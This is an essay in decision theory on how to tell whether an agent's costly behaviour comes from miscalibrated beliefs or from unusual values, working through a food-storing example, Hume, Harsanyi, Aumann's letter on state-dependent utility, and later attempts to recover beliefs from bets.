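# Wrong beliefs or different values? Judging agents whose expectations are miscalibrated

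## How one action can come from a wrong belief or from an unusual value

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. Its standard account explains an action by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much the agent cares about it. Economists, psychologists and biologists all use this account and face the same difficulty. When a person or animal keeps doing something that serves them badly, such as storing far more food than they will ever eat, the fault could lie in their expectations or their values, and the behavior often looks the same either way. The fault could also lie in a habit that depends on neither, and sometimes there is no fault.

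Better information would help someone who hoards because she overrates the danger, but it is no use to someone who hoards because she likes a full larder. An adviser who "corrects" the second person may only be imposing his own tastes.

### Expected utility, priors and calibration

A utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

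$$EU(a)=\sum_o p(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest sum of probability-weighted utilities, but people use "utility" in different senses. In the comments under Houshalter's forum post *Against Expected Utility*, one critic says a utility function only encodes the choices a consistent agent would make, while Houshalter means a value someone assigns to outcomes beforehand. We need something closer to Houshalter's sense to ask whether an agent's values are at fault, because a function that only encodes the agent's choices can never conflict with them.

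A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it takes in a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising it. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* the evidence, then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

A commenter under the same post illustrates this with cards. Somebody picks one of the four aces, not necessarily at random. One onlooker assigns a probability of 0.4 to each black ace and 0.1 to each red ace, while another assigns 0.2 to each black ace and 0.3 to each red ace. When they learn that the card is red, both rule out the black aces, rescale the remaining probabilities, and end at 0.5 for hearts and 0.5 for diamonds. Most evidence is weaker than that, and an agent's final probabilities still depend partly on its initial ones.

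Houshalter holds that nobody can argue about priors. The commenter replies that statisticians do it constantly, because every practical problem forces them to choose a prior and consider whether it is appropriate. The reply seems right, at least where a prior can be checked against a frequency and so can be wrong rather than just different. An agent's expectations are calibrated when they match the frequency of events, so that events it rates at 0.02 happen about twice in a hundred times, and miscalibrated when they don't.

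### Four households that store food

A household decides each autumn whether to store food for the winter. It loses 10 units by storing food. If a shortage comes, it loses another 100 units without a store and nothing more with one. Storing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is above 0.1, because only then is the expected loss from a shortage more than 10 units. The true chance is 0.02, so a store prevents an average loss of 2 units a year. A household that weighs the losses this way is therefore 8 units a year worse off, on average, if it stores food.

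Four households keep one anyway.

The pessimistic household thinks the chance of a shortage is 0.15. It rates the loss from a shortage at 100, so it estimates the benefit of a store at 0.15 × 100 = 15.

The **averse** household knows that the chance of a shortage is 0.02, but it counts one as a loss of 750. Its expected loss is therefore also 0.02 × 750 = 15.

The **store-proud** household correctly estimates both the chance of a shortage and the resulting loss, which gives a benefit of 2. It also values owning a store at 13, whether or not a shortage occurs, so the total is again 15.

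The **rule-following** household fills its cellar every autumn because that is what people do in autumn. It acts on a heuristic, a simple rule that an agent follows without working out probabilities and utilities.

Investing and giving can be as ambiguous as stocking a larder. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes an investor, Bart, who buys bonds rather than stocks. He may dread losing money because it is his retirement fund, or he may have grown up during a crash and overrate the chance of a loss. The post also imagines two philanthropists who move their money from malaria prevention to research on AI alignment. Both used to think the research had a 0.001% chance of saving the equivalent of 10 billion lives, or 100,000 lives in expectation. April now thinks the chance is 10%, while Autumn keeps the old chance but now counts success as 100 trillion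 lives. Each arrives at a billion expected lives and makes the same donation.

An observer who wants to know more about the households could start by changing the price. At a cost of 14, all four keep storing. At 20, the pessimistic, averse and store-proud households stop, because each puts the benefit at 15, while the rule-following household keeps storing. Changing the price therefore identifies the rule-following household but can't distinguish the other three, because they all stop at the same price.

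Two other interventions better distinguish a wrong belief from an unusual value. In the information test, the observer corrects the household's expectation and sees whether its conduct changes. In the guarantee test, the observer removes the danger in a way the household accepts, such as by having a neighbouring town with a full granary sign a contract, and sees whether the precaution continues.

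| Household | Benefit it sees in a store | Cost rises to 20 | Information test | Guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | stops | stops (benefit falls to 2) | stops (benefit falls to 0) |
| Averse | 0.02 × 750 = 15 | stops | goes on (still 15) | stops (benefit falls to 0) |
| Store-proud | 0.02 × 100 + 13 = 15 | stops | goes on (still 15) | goes on (benefit falls to 13) |
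| Rule-following | none worked out | goes on | goes on | goes on |

Both tests depend on the household updating its beliefs when it hears the news. If a pessimistic household hears "0.02" and does not believe it, it will keep storing. If it also distrusts the guarantee, its row in the table will match the store-proud household's. Some agents also revise slowly, or not at all, for other reasons. So it helps to ask the household for its estimate after the correction as well as before.

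Cases that mix a wrong belief with an unusual value are even easier to misjudge. Suppose a household puts the chance of a loss at 0.05 and its size at 300, so the expected benefit of acting is again 15. Correcting the chance lowers the benefit to 0.02 × 300 = 6, so the household stops, and a hasty observer blames its beliefs. But lowering the loss to 100 and leaving the belief alone would have cut the benefit to 5, and the household would also have stopped. Stopping under the information test therefore shows that the conduct depended on the wrong belief, but not that the household's values were ordinary.

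A wrong probability matters even if a suitable utility yields the same decision, because the agent can no longer use evidence properly, as a comment under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out. The commenter compares a startup with a 10% chance of making 9 billion dollars to one with a 90% chance of making 1 billion. Both have the same expected profit. Evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail raises the 10% to about 18%, nearly double, but raises the 90% only to about 95%.

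The same thing happens to the households if a dry summer provides two-to-one evidence of a shortage. The pessimistic household's probability of a shortage rises from 0.15 to about 0.26, so it now puts the benefit of storing at 26. The averse household's probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.039, which at 750 per shortage makes the benefit 29. The store-proud household's benefit rises only to 17. In the spring all three households would have stopped storing at the same price, but now they stop at three different prices. This assumes that they agree about how strong the evidence is. If they disagree, the gaps can close again, which is one reason why choices alone do not determine beliefs.

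### Hume on false suppositions

The philosopher David Hume made nearly the same distinction as the information test in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argues that an idea is true if it agrees with the thing it represents. A passion cannot contradict the truth because it represents nothing. An angry man's anger is no more a copy of something else than his height is. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve their end. Even then, he writes, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment."

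Hume's example is close to being an information test. A man wants a fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, and he stops wanting it once he is convinced that it will not. Similarly, the pessimistic household stops wanting a store once its false estimate is corrected, and the estimate was what deserved the complaint. Hume would have no complaint against the averse and store-proud households. He saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, so he would hardly object to 750. His verdict on the rule-following household would depend on its history. If it took up the rule to save money, it chose a means that does not work, and Hume could blame the judgement behind that choice. If it never took up the rule for any purpose, it is hard to see what judgement he could blame.

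One might object to Hume on two points. First, he treats "false" and "unreasonable" as the same, but a false belief can be reasonable. If the true chance of a shortage is 0.02 a year, about one household in eight will see exactly one shortage in its first seven years, and its records will show a frequency of 0.14. If that household believes the chance is 0.15, it is miscalibrated, but it may have reasoned well from an unlucky sample. Second, Hume claims that passions yield "without any opposition" the moment people see the mistake. This is a psychological prediction, and it could be false of many people even if he is right about where the blame belongs.

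Asking people for their reasons will not always reveal whether they acted from a wrong belief or an unusual value. Hume observes that calm desires produce so little emotion that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. A household that enjoys the sight of full shelves, for example, may sincerely describe that enjoyment as prudence.

### What "true utility" can mean

A rival approach is to judge an agent by its results. On this view, an agent does well to the extent that it achieves its true utility, meaning what would in fact serve it, and a false belief counts against it only when the belief does harm. The verdicts can differ from Hume's in both directions. If a store cost only 1, the pessimistic household would be right to keep one, because even at a 0.02 chance of a shortage the store saves 2 on average. Its belief would still be false but would do no harm. In a valley where the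 chance of a shortage really was 0.15, the rule-following household would come out ahead by an average of 5 a year without holding any belief about shortages.

This makes everything turn on what would serve the agent, and people use the phrase for quite different things.

Many economists judge welfare by preferences of some kind. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* separates a person's actual preferences, which show in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Suppose Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be quite ineffective, but Ron believes the reverse and asks for B. Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should go by Ron's informed preference, which is for A. The pessimistic household is in the same position as Ron. With the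 right information it would not store, and storing leaves it 8 a year worse off. The averse and store-proud households already have the right information, and by their informed preferences each gains 5 a year from storing.

Others mean experienced welfare, or how the agent's life actually feels. Harsanyi rejects this standard. People do not want to live in a fool's paradise, he argues, and parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, not themselves. He also repeats a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Judged by how those weeks felt, Freud probably chose badly. Judged by his informed preferences he chose well. With the pessimistic household the disagreement runs the other way. Its fear is groundless, but its relief at a full cellar is real, and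 if a winter without a store would bring it worry worth more than 8, then storing does improve its experienced welfare for as long as the false belief lasts. (Correcting the belief would be cheaper.)

Experienced welfare also blurs the boundary between belief and value. Suppose the averse household's 750 is a forecast of how much misery a shortage would cause it, and real shortages cause only 100. Then the 750 is a wrong belief used as a utility. An information test that corrects only the chance of a shortage would miss this error. The man in Hume's fruit example makes the same kind of mistake, since he is wrong about the taste but may be right about his chances of getting the fruit.

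The evolutionary standard is reproductive success, which can differ from both of the other standards. If shortages kill children, 750 might be a fair measure of the damage in lost descendants, and 100 might be too low, regardless of what the household wants or feels.

Besides correcting for information, Harsanyi excludes preferences that he calls spurious, such as those of people who wash their hands extremely often under a compulsion, which he considers contrary to what they truly prefer. For drug addiction he has a usable criterion. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he wants to stop, and takes steps such as seeking medical help, then stopping is his real preference even though he keeps giving in. If he decides on reflection to carry on, then that is his real preference. For the hand-washer, Harsanyi says only that the compulsion is obvious. This looks like a weak spot,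 because the store-proud household also keeps doing something that an onlooker can see no good reason for.

### Is there a rational agent underneath the errors?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make the most direct attack on this way of thinking in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They object to the step from what a person chose to what she would have chosen without mistakes. They call this step preference purification and find it throughout behavioural welfare economics, the field that tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. They argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent with complete and coherent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell, so that correcting for inattention, bad arithmetic and weak will would reveal her true preferences. But nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent, or given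 much reason to think that it exists.

In a well-known experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug asked a median price of 7.12 dollars to give it up, while students who were choosing between a mug and money valued it at 3.12. No fact about mugs makes 7.12 too high rather than 3.12 too low, even though the difference looks irrational. The store-proud household could easily have the same problem. Suppose it values owning a store at 13 when its cellar is already full and at 6 when the cellar is empty, which is roughly the ratio for the mugs. Adding the 2 that the store saves on average brings the benefit to 15 with a full cellar and 8 with an empty one. If storing costs 10, the household should continue if it already stores but should not start if it doesn't, and in neither case does it have a false belief to correct.

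Even perfect reasoning may not settle which option a person should choose. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all published information, enormous powers of thought and complete self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake. If those considerations do not produce a unique ranking, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without breaking any principle of sound reasoning.

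They also argue that a person can act as if she held a false belief without holding it. Some economists estimate from a person's choices how much weight she gives to each probability, and then "correct" the weights to match the real probabilities. But in the experiments in question, the experimenter has just told her the probabilities. If she has just heard that an event has a 1% chance and is asked how likely it is, she will presumably say 1%. The averse household can be misread in the same way. Anyone who assumes that a shortage costs it 100 will infer from its behavior that it believes the chance of a shortage is 0.15, when it doesn't believe that.

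Infante and colleagues concede that some choices can be called mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and the economists call this a mistake because the options can be ranked objectively by price. A belief about how often shortages occur can similarly be checked against how often they do occur. So the objection seems much weaker against the verdict on the pessimistic household than against any attempt to say what the store-proud household "really" wants.

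That suggests a reply for people who rely on informed preferences. They can treat an informed preference as a prediction of what the actual household would do if one condition changed, and the information test changes that condition. The household is told the figure is 0.02, believes it, and stops storing. We can explain this without an inner agent. Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, which is perhaps too cautious when only one belief is false, since we can correct that belief and watch what the household does. His definition also requires the person to make "full use" of the information, and defenders would do better to require less, because this requirement is what brings in SuperReasoner.

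The philosopher Daniel Hausman tried to defend a somewhat stronger claim. Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, and Hausman thought this was enough to show that Joe would rather have the fruit, without assuming an inner agent. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that the regret also depends on context. When Joe is not hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. If he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted the fruit. Treating the Joe at the mirror as the real one assumes what is in dispute. This seems a fair objection in Joe's case, but it does not apply to the pessimistic household, whose estimate of 0.15 is wrong in every context.

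When context does change the valuation, one method tries to do without a true preference. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel accept a person's ranking of two options if it stays the same across contexts, set aside choices made while attention or reasoning was impaired, and leave any remaining ambiguity unresolved. Whether this escapes the charge is still disputed. Thoma (2021) argues that it can if we rethink what welfare measurement is for, while Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, maintains that most normative work in behavioural economics still relies on an inner rational agent. By Bernheim and Rangel's method, the household whose valuation depends on whether its cellar is full should store if a store costs less than 8 and should not if it costs more than 15. The method gives no answer between those prices, a range that includes the actual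 price of 10.

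## A bet on a spouse's survival: why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

A side bet looks like an easy way to tell the pessimistic household from the averse one. If both are offered a ticket that pays 100 in a shortage, the pessimistic household should pay up to 15 for it and the averse household only 2. The ticket is worth more to the household that thinks a shortage is more likely, regardless of how much either dreads one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed this way of measuring beliefs in works published in the 1930s, and it is still the standard approach in economics.

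It assumes that money is worth as much to a household in a shortage as in a good year. But a hungry household might value an extra coin far more than usual, or far less if there is no bread left to buy.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) had provided the axioms for the betting method. The economist Jacques Drèze later published the letter (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*) with an essay of his own.

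In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, suggests that Mr Smith could be a surgeon who is familiar with the procedure, and that his wife might want his opinion of her chances before she agrees to it. She could ask him, but economists prefer bets because they want to know the beliefs that a person is ready to act on. So a decision theorist offers Mr Smith bets on the outcome of the operation.

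Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. An extra 100 dollars is worth 3 units of utility to him if she lives, since they can spend it together, and 1 unit if she dies, with smaller sums worth proportionally less. He will then pay at most 75 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if she lives. At that price he gains 25 dollars if she lives, which is worth 0.75 units, and loses 75 dollars if she dies, which is also worth 0.75 units. Since he considers the two outcomes equally likely, he breaks even in expected utility.

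An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Mr Smith whether or not his wife survives will conclude that he puts her chances at 75%. If half of these operations succeed, the observer will also call him over-optimistic, although he is perfectly calibrated. A bookmaker could sell such tickets to husbands like him and make an average of 25 dollars on each, but that wouldn't prove their beliefs wrong, because Mr Smith has paid a fair price by his own valuation.

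Savage accepted that the problem was serious. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes him as being "willing to live with it until something better comes along." He also suggested describing the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith is choosing among outcomes such as "50 dollars and the operation has failed" and "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", rather than among sums of money, and nobody expects those two outcomes to have the same utility.

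This is a sensible description of his situation, but it doesn't fit well into Savage's theory, which needs preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. As Baccelli points out, one of those assignments gives Mr Smith "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails, and it is hard to say what he should pay for that. The suggestion also rules out by definition an assumption that economists who study health insurance find useful and routinely make, that money is worth more or less to someone depending on whether he is ill.

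### How to change the belief and keep every choice

Mr Smith's utility is state-dependent, meaning that a prize's value to him depends on which state of the world occurs. Once an observer allows for this, the difficulty of inferring beliefs from choices extends well beyond bets on a spouse's survival.

Write *p*(*s*) for the agent's probability of state *s*, and *u<sub>s</sub>*(*x*) for the utility of prize *x* in that state. Choose any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state. Multiply each probability by its number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one:

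$$\sigma(s)=\frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t p(t)\,a(t)},\qquad w_s(x)=\frac{u_s(x)}{a(s)}$$

Now take a bet *f* that pays *f*(*s*) in state *s*, and work out its expected utility with the new beliefs and the new values. The factors *a*(*s*) cancel inside the sum:

$$\sum_s \sigma(s)\,w_s(f(s))=\frac{1}{\sum_t p(t)\,a(t)}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

The right-hand side is the old expected utility divided by a constant that is the same for every bet, so the new beliefs and values rank all bets as the old ones did.

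With a factor of 1.5 if his wife lives and 0.5 if she dies, Mr Smith's even chances become 0.75 and 0.25, and 100 dollars becomes worth 2 either way. A second man, Mr Jones, who really had those beliefs and values would also pay 75 dollars for the ticket and would match Mr Smith on every other bet about the operation. If half of these operations succeed, only Mr Jones is over-optimistic.

Other descriptions fit Mr Smith's choices just as well as these two. For example, an observer could say that he gives his wife a 10% chance of surviving, and that 100 dollars is worth 15 to him if she lives and about 0.56 if she dies. Any probabilities can fit his choices if the values are adjusted to match, as long as none of the probabilities is zero.

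We also can't tell from his bets how much he wants her to live. A husband who adored his wife could make the same bets as one who merely found her company useful. Adding a million units of utility to every outcome in which she survives raises every bet's expected utility by the same amount, a million times her chance of survival, so the ranking of the bets stays the same.

Smith and Jones will keep offering the same price for the ticket as new evidence arrives, provided they agree about how strong it is. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the spouse will survive as if she will die. Smith's probability of survival rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and Jones's from 3/4 to 6/7. Smith now weighs a dollar if she lives against a dollar if she dies at (2/3 × 3) to (1/3 × 1), which is six to one. For Jones the ratio is (6/7 × 2) to (1/7 × 2), also six to one, so both will pay about 86 dollars. The pessimistic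 and averse households did make different choices after a dry summer, but they had only agreed about one purchase. They would have disagreed about a ticket on the shortage from the start, provided that money was worth the same to them in every season.

The information test works better. If both men are told that half of these operations succeed, and they accept the figure, Jones's limit falls to 50 dollars and Smith's stays at 75. But someone already convinced that Smith believed the chance was 75% could say that Smith ignored the news, and his bets would not refute this.

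### What Savage's axioms secure

Savage's theorem seems to give a stronger result. If a person's preferences among bets satisfy Savage's axioms, they maximise expected utility for some probability and some utility function, and textbooks add that the probability is unique. Two of the axioms matter for Mr Smith's case. P3 requires, roughly, that if he prefers one prize to another outright, he also prefers it given any event that he doesn't treat as irrelevant. P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events he would rather bet on.

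Baccelli tests these axioms on four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In all four, *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives.

| Without her he would be | Worth of *x* dollars if she dies | Axiom he violates | His belief that she will die | Belief an observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | P4 | 1/2 | none that is consistent |
| Ascetic | −*x* | P3 | 1/3 | less likely than an impossible event |
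| Downhearted | *x*/2 | none | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Devastated | the same for every *x* | none | 1/2 | 0 |

The cautious husband chooses between two tickets for the same prize. One wins if his wife dies. The other wins if she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which he thinks has a chance of 1 in 10. With a prize of 100 dollars he prefers the second ticket, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. With a prize of 9 dollars he prefers the first, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. Because his choice depends on the size of the prize, an observer can see that something is wrong. The ascetic husband's choices are even odder, because he prefers a ticket on an impossible event to a ticket on his wife's death. He would rather have a dollar than nothing overall, but he doesn't want one if she dies.

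The downhearted and devastated husbands are more worrying because their preferences satisfy every axiom, yet the theorem assigns them beliefs they don't hold. The devastated husband thinks his wife is as likely to die as to survive, but no amount of money would matter to him if she died. He therefore won't pay anything for a bet that pays out on her death, and the observer infers that he gives her death a probability of zero.

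*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness to an implicit assumption that "constant acts are constant utility acts". A constant act pays the same prize in every state, such as 100 dollars whether the spouse lives or dies. Savage's axioms can ensure only that the person's choices are consistent with such an act having the same utility in every state, not that it actually does.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the point in 1990 with prizes in different currencies, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a small version of their argument. In dollars and euros, a trader is indifferent between 100 dollars if some event happens and 100 dollars if it doesn't. A euro will trade for one dollar if the event happens and two if it doesn't. He is therefore indifferent between 200 euros if it happens and 100 euros if it doesn't, because each is worth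 200 dollars when he gets it. Someone who treats a dollar as the constant prize would infer that he gives the event a probability of 1/2, while someone who treats a euro as constant would infer 1/3. The trader's opinions are the same in both cases, and both sets of bets can satisfy Savage's axioms.

The observer needs a prize that is equally valuable to the trader in every state, but cannot identify one from the trader's choices among bets. Even the currency the trader spends may not qualify, because prices in dollars might also depend on the event, in which case a dollar's value would vary across states as a euro's does.

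Ramsey tried to avoid the difficulty by starting from an event whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself. An observer who relies on choices would look for an event on which the agent is as willing to place any prize as on its opposite, and would give it a probability of one half. But a wife's survival could pass this test even if her husband cared about it more than almost anything else and put her chances at 1/4. He would be equally willing to place a prize on her survival or her death if money were worth three times as much to him with her alive, because 1/4 × 3 equals 3/4 × 1. As Baccelli says, starting from an event the agent doesn't care about amounts to assuming that the problem is solved.

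According to Baccelli, an observer can safely conclude only that a person who cares what he receives in some event thinks the event possible. That is right if the observer assumes nothing about what money is worth to the person, but an observer can usually assume something. Suppose Mrs Smith is sure that money would be worth at least as much to her husband with her alive, and at most three times as much. His 75-dollar limit implies apparent odds of three to one that she survives. The odds he actually believes must then lie between one to one and three to one. He therefore puts her chance between 50% and 75%, which may be enough for her to make up her mind.

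### Asking about lotteries that nobody could offer

One way to recover the belief is to measure the utilities separately and divide them out. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed doing this with hypothetical lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. Mr Smith has to imagine that each lottery's stated probabilities are true, so his answers don't depend on his own opinion of the operation.

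Let the worst outcome, in which she dies and he gets nothing, have a utility of 0, and the best, in which she lives and he gets 100 dollars, a utility of 100,000. The questioner asks him what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be exactly as good as her living for certain and his getting no money. Suppose he says 0.99997. Then her living without the money has a utility of 99,997, and the 100 dollars adds 3. Suppose he also says that her dying and his getting 100 dollars is as good as a 0.00001 chance of the best outcome. Then the money adds 1 if she dies. His real bets show that a dollar if she lives counts three times as much in his choices as a dollar if she dies. His answers about the lotteries show that the dollar is also worth three times as much to him if she lives, which accounts for the whole difference, so he must think she is as likely to live as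 to die.

These numbers are not especially strange. A man with these numbers would accept an extra risk to his wife of 3 in 100,000 for 100 dollars, a rate of about 3.3 million dollars for her life. But this interpretation depends on whether he can tell 3 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000 when he thinks about her death, and few people could do that reliably.

Baccelli has a deeper worry about what it means to prefer one of these lotteries to another. An ordinary choice starts from one set of beliefs, but here Mr Smith has to compare his wife's certain survival with her certain death, and no one could believe in both when choosing. Baccelli calls these impossible choices, though he still thinks something like them is unavoidable if the agent cannot influence the event. The method also requires Mr Smith to rank prizes within each state the same way in imagination as in his real bets.

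If an economist will take his word about imaginary lotteries, why not take his word that he thinks her chances are even? Baccelli answers that the method still takes part of its evidence from real bets, so the belief it infers is partly one that the agent acts on. That seems true, but it is a smaller advantage over asking than economists might have hoped. The method does clearly succeed in explaining why the devastated husband won't bet on her death: money is worth nothing to him, whichever way he is asked. For the same reason, the method can't recover his probability. But without the method, an observer could not tell him from a man who was certain that she would live.

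### Events that the agent can influence

Drèze looked for the missing information in cases where people can affect the events they bet on. Economists call this moral hazard and usually treat it as a nuisance. An archer who will win 100 dollars if he misses a target can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how accurate he thinks he is.

It can help all the same, for a reason that shows up in the algebra. Suppose that a person can choose among several sets of probabilities by acting in different ways, and picks the best set for whatever bet she holds. The observer can still try to rescale her beliefs by factors *a*(*s*). But the same factors now have to work for every set at once, because she compares bets that would lead her to act differently. For each set *p* that she can bring about, the rescaled probabilities must add up to one:

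$$\sum_s p(s)\,a(s)=1$$

With one set of probabilities there is only one equation, and many sets of factors satisfy it. Suppose instead that there are two states and she can bring about either (1/2, 1/2) or (1/4, 3/4). Both equations hold only if each factor equals one, which rules out any rescaling and fixes her beliefs. In general, the observer needs as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

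Drèze and Aldo Rustichini concluded that beliefs are fully identified if and only if the agent thinks she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose there are three states, and the agent can choose any probabilities that make the first and third equally likely. She can influence the probability of every state, but the factors 1/2, 1 and 3/2 satisfy the equation for each set of probabilities she can choose, because they add as much to the third state's probability as they subtract from the first's. An observer could therefore equally well describe her as always believing that the third state is three times as likely as the first, with values adjusted to match.

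Baccelli also objects that, even when the method works, it measures what the agent thinks would happen if she acted in one way or another. Someone who wants to borrow her opinion wants to know what she thinks will happen regardless of what she does, and there may be no way to separate that from her opinion of her own influence. The method also relies on the agent having some influence over the event, and Mr Smith has none over his wife's survival, at least once someone else is operating on her. Drèze admitted that his approach was no use for the weather or the economy.

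Baccelli found that something similar can happen without any influence. Some people seem to hold several sets of probabilities at once and to judge each bet by whichever set makes it look worst. They too use different probabilities for different bets, so the same equations apply and can rule out every rescaling. Awkwardly, this means choices may pin down the beliefs of someone who departs from expected utility, though they can never do so for someone who follows it. Even this assumes that the worth of money in a state doesn't vary with the bet. It is also debatable whether these sets measure only the person's beliefs or also her dislike of uncertainty.

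### Betting on something the agent has no stake in

The betting method is much more reliable when the person doesn't care about the event itself. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and a gambler prefers a bet that pays 90 dollars if the next flip is tails to one that pays 100 dollars if it is heads. Either he gives tails a probability above 0.526, or money is worth at least 11% more to him after tails. It is very hard to think of a reason why money would be worth more to him after tails, so his choice is good evidence of a mistaken belief.

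Tsakas tries to extend bets like these to events that matter to the bettor. In his example, a man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year. As with Mr Smith, money would be worth more to her if her husband recovered. He is now eligible for a trial of a promising drug, in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows this, but not which he will get.

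She bets on whether he got the placebo instead of on his recovery. She makes one bet that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each bet his health is fixed, so money is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or not, and the odds she accepts reveal her beliefs.

Suppose she thinks that the drug would raise his chances to 30%. Averaged over drug and placebo, his chance of recovery is then 20%. If he recovers, the probability that he had the placebo is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If he doesn't, it is 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625. The observer learns these two figures from her bets and already knows that the overall chance of the placebo is 0.5. Calling the average chance of recovery *r*, the observer can solve

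$$0.25\,r+0.5625\,(1-r)=0.5$$

and finds that *r* is 0.2. Her estimate for a husband on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is the belief that the observer was looking for.

Other proxies cost less than a drug trial. Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. She then bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan.

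As Tsakas acknowledges, the method still rests on an assumption that her choices can't confirm, which is that she has no stake in the proxy once her husband's health is settled. Someone who would be bitter that her husband stayed paralysed because he drew the placebo would violate it, and so would someone who worried about side effects. But the observer can choose the proxy after learning what the person cares about, and can look for one where the assumption is easy to believe. The method looks like the most practical of the repairs.

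This method requires the woman to reason backwards from a recovery to the treatment using Bayes' rule, and small errors in her reasoning produce larger ones in the observer's estimate. If her bets put the second figure at 0.58 instead of 0.5625, the observer's estimate of her belief rises from 10% to about 12%. If she thought the drug barely worked, the two figures would be close together, and much smaller errors would make the estimate unreliable. Tsakas proposes collecting further data on how people revise their beliefs and then correcting for their errors.

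### Is there a fact about what Mr Smith believes?

Some theorists have replied that this problem does not need fixing. In their view, if two descriptions of Mr Smith predict the same bets, the choice between them is a convention, like the choice of a unit. Karni writes that the uniqueness of Savage's probability depends on "the convention that the utility function be state-independent", though he has spent much of his career trying to improve on that convention. Someone who accepts this view can stop dividing the product *p*(*s*) × *u<sub>s</sub>*(*x*) into a belief and a value, because the products alone are enough to predict how Mr Smith will bet. Robert Nau has argued that they are also enough for much of economics.

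This view is hard to fault as a way of predicting bets. But it can't tell us whether Mr Smith is miscalibrated, because on this view he has no probability of his own to compare with how often the operation succeeds. He would count as over-optimistic if we assumed that a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not his spouse survives, and as accurate if we assumed that of something else instead, and neither assumption would be more correct.

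Mrs Smith could object that she wanted a surgeon's opinion. If the decision theorist reports 75% but her husband thinks her chances are even, she may consent to an operation she would otherwise have refused. The report describes his bets adequately, so it must be wrong about something else. This is the best reason to agree with Tsakas that people have actual beliefs, which their choices only partly reveal. Investors who consult a property expert are in the same position, because they want to know what the expert thinks will happen to prices and care little about how he would bet.

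A conventionalist can answer that she should have asked him. Nau says something similar, that a true probability, if it makes sense at all, is something people report in words with nothing to back it up. But Mr Smith's words do have some backing, because his opinion also shows in what he tells other patients with the same illness, whether the result surprises him, and how he reacts to the hospital's records. Jones would differ from him in all of these.

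Some philosophers think that beliefs are nothing more than this wider pattern. On their view, a person believes and wants whatever would make the best sense of everything he says and does. They can agree with Mrs Smith that the report was wrong, because "even chances, and money means less without her" makes better sense of Mr Smith's conduct as a whole than "75%, and money means the same". They disagree with realists like Tsakas only if two descriptions fit his entire conduct equally well. Realists would say that one of them could still be the true one, and it isn't clear what could settle the matter. The disagreement probably makes little difference to judging a person's expectations, since both sides would look for the same evidence and neither would rely on his bets alone.

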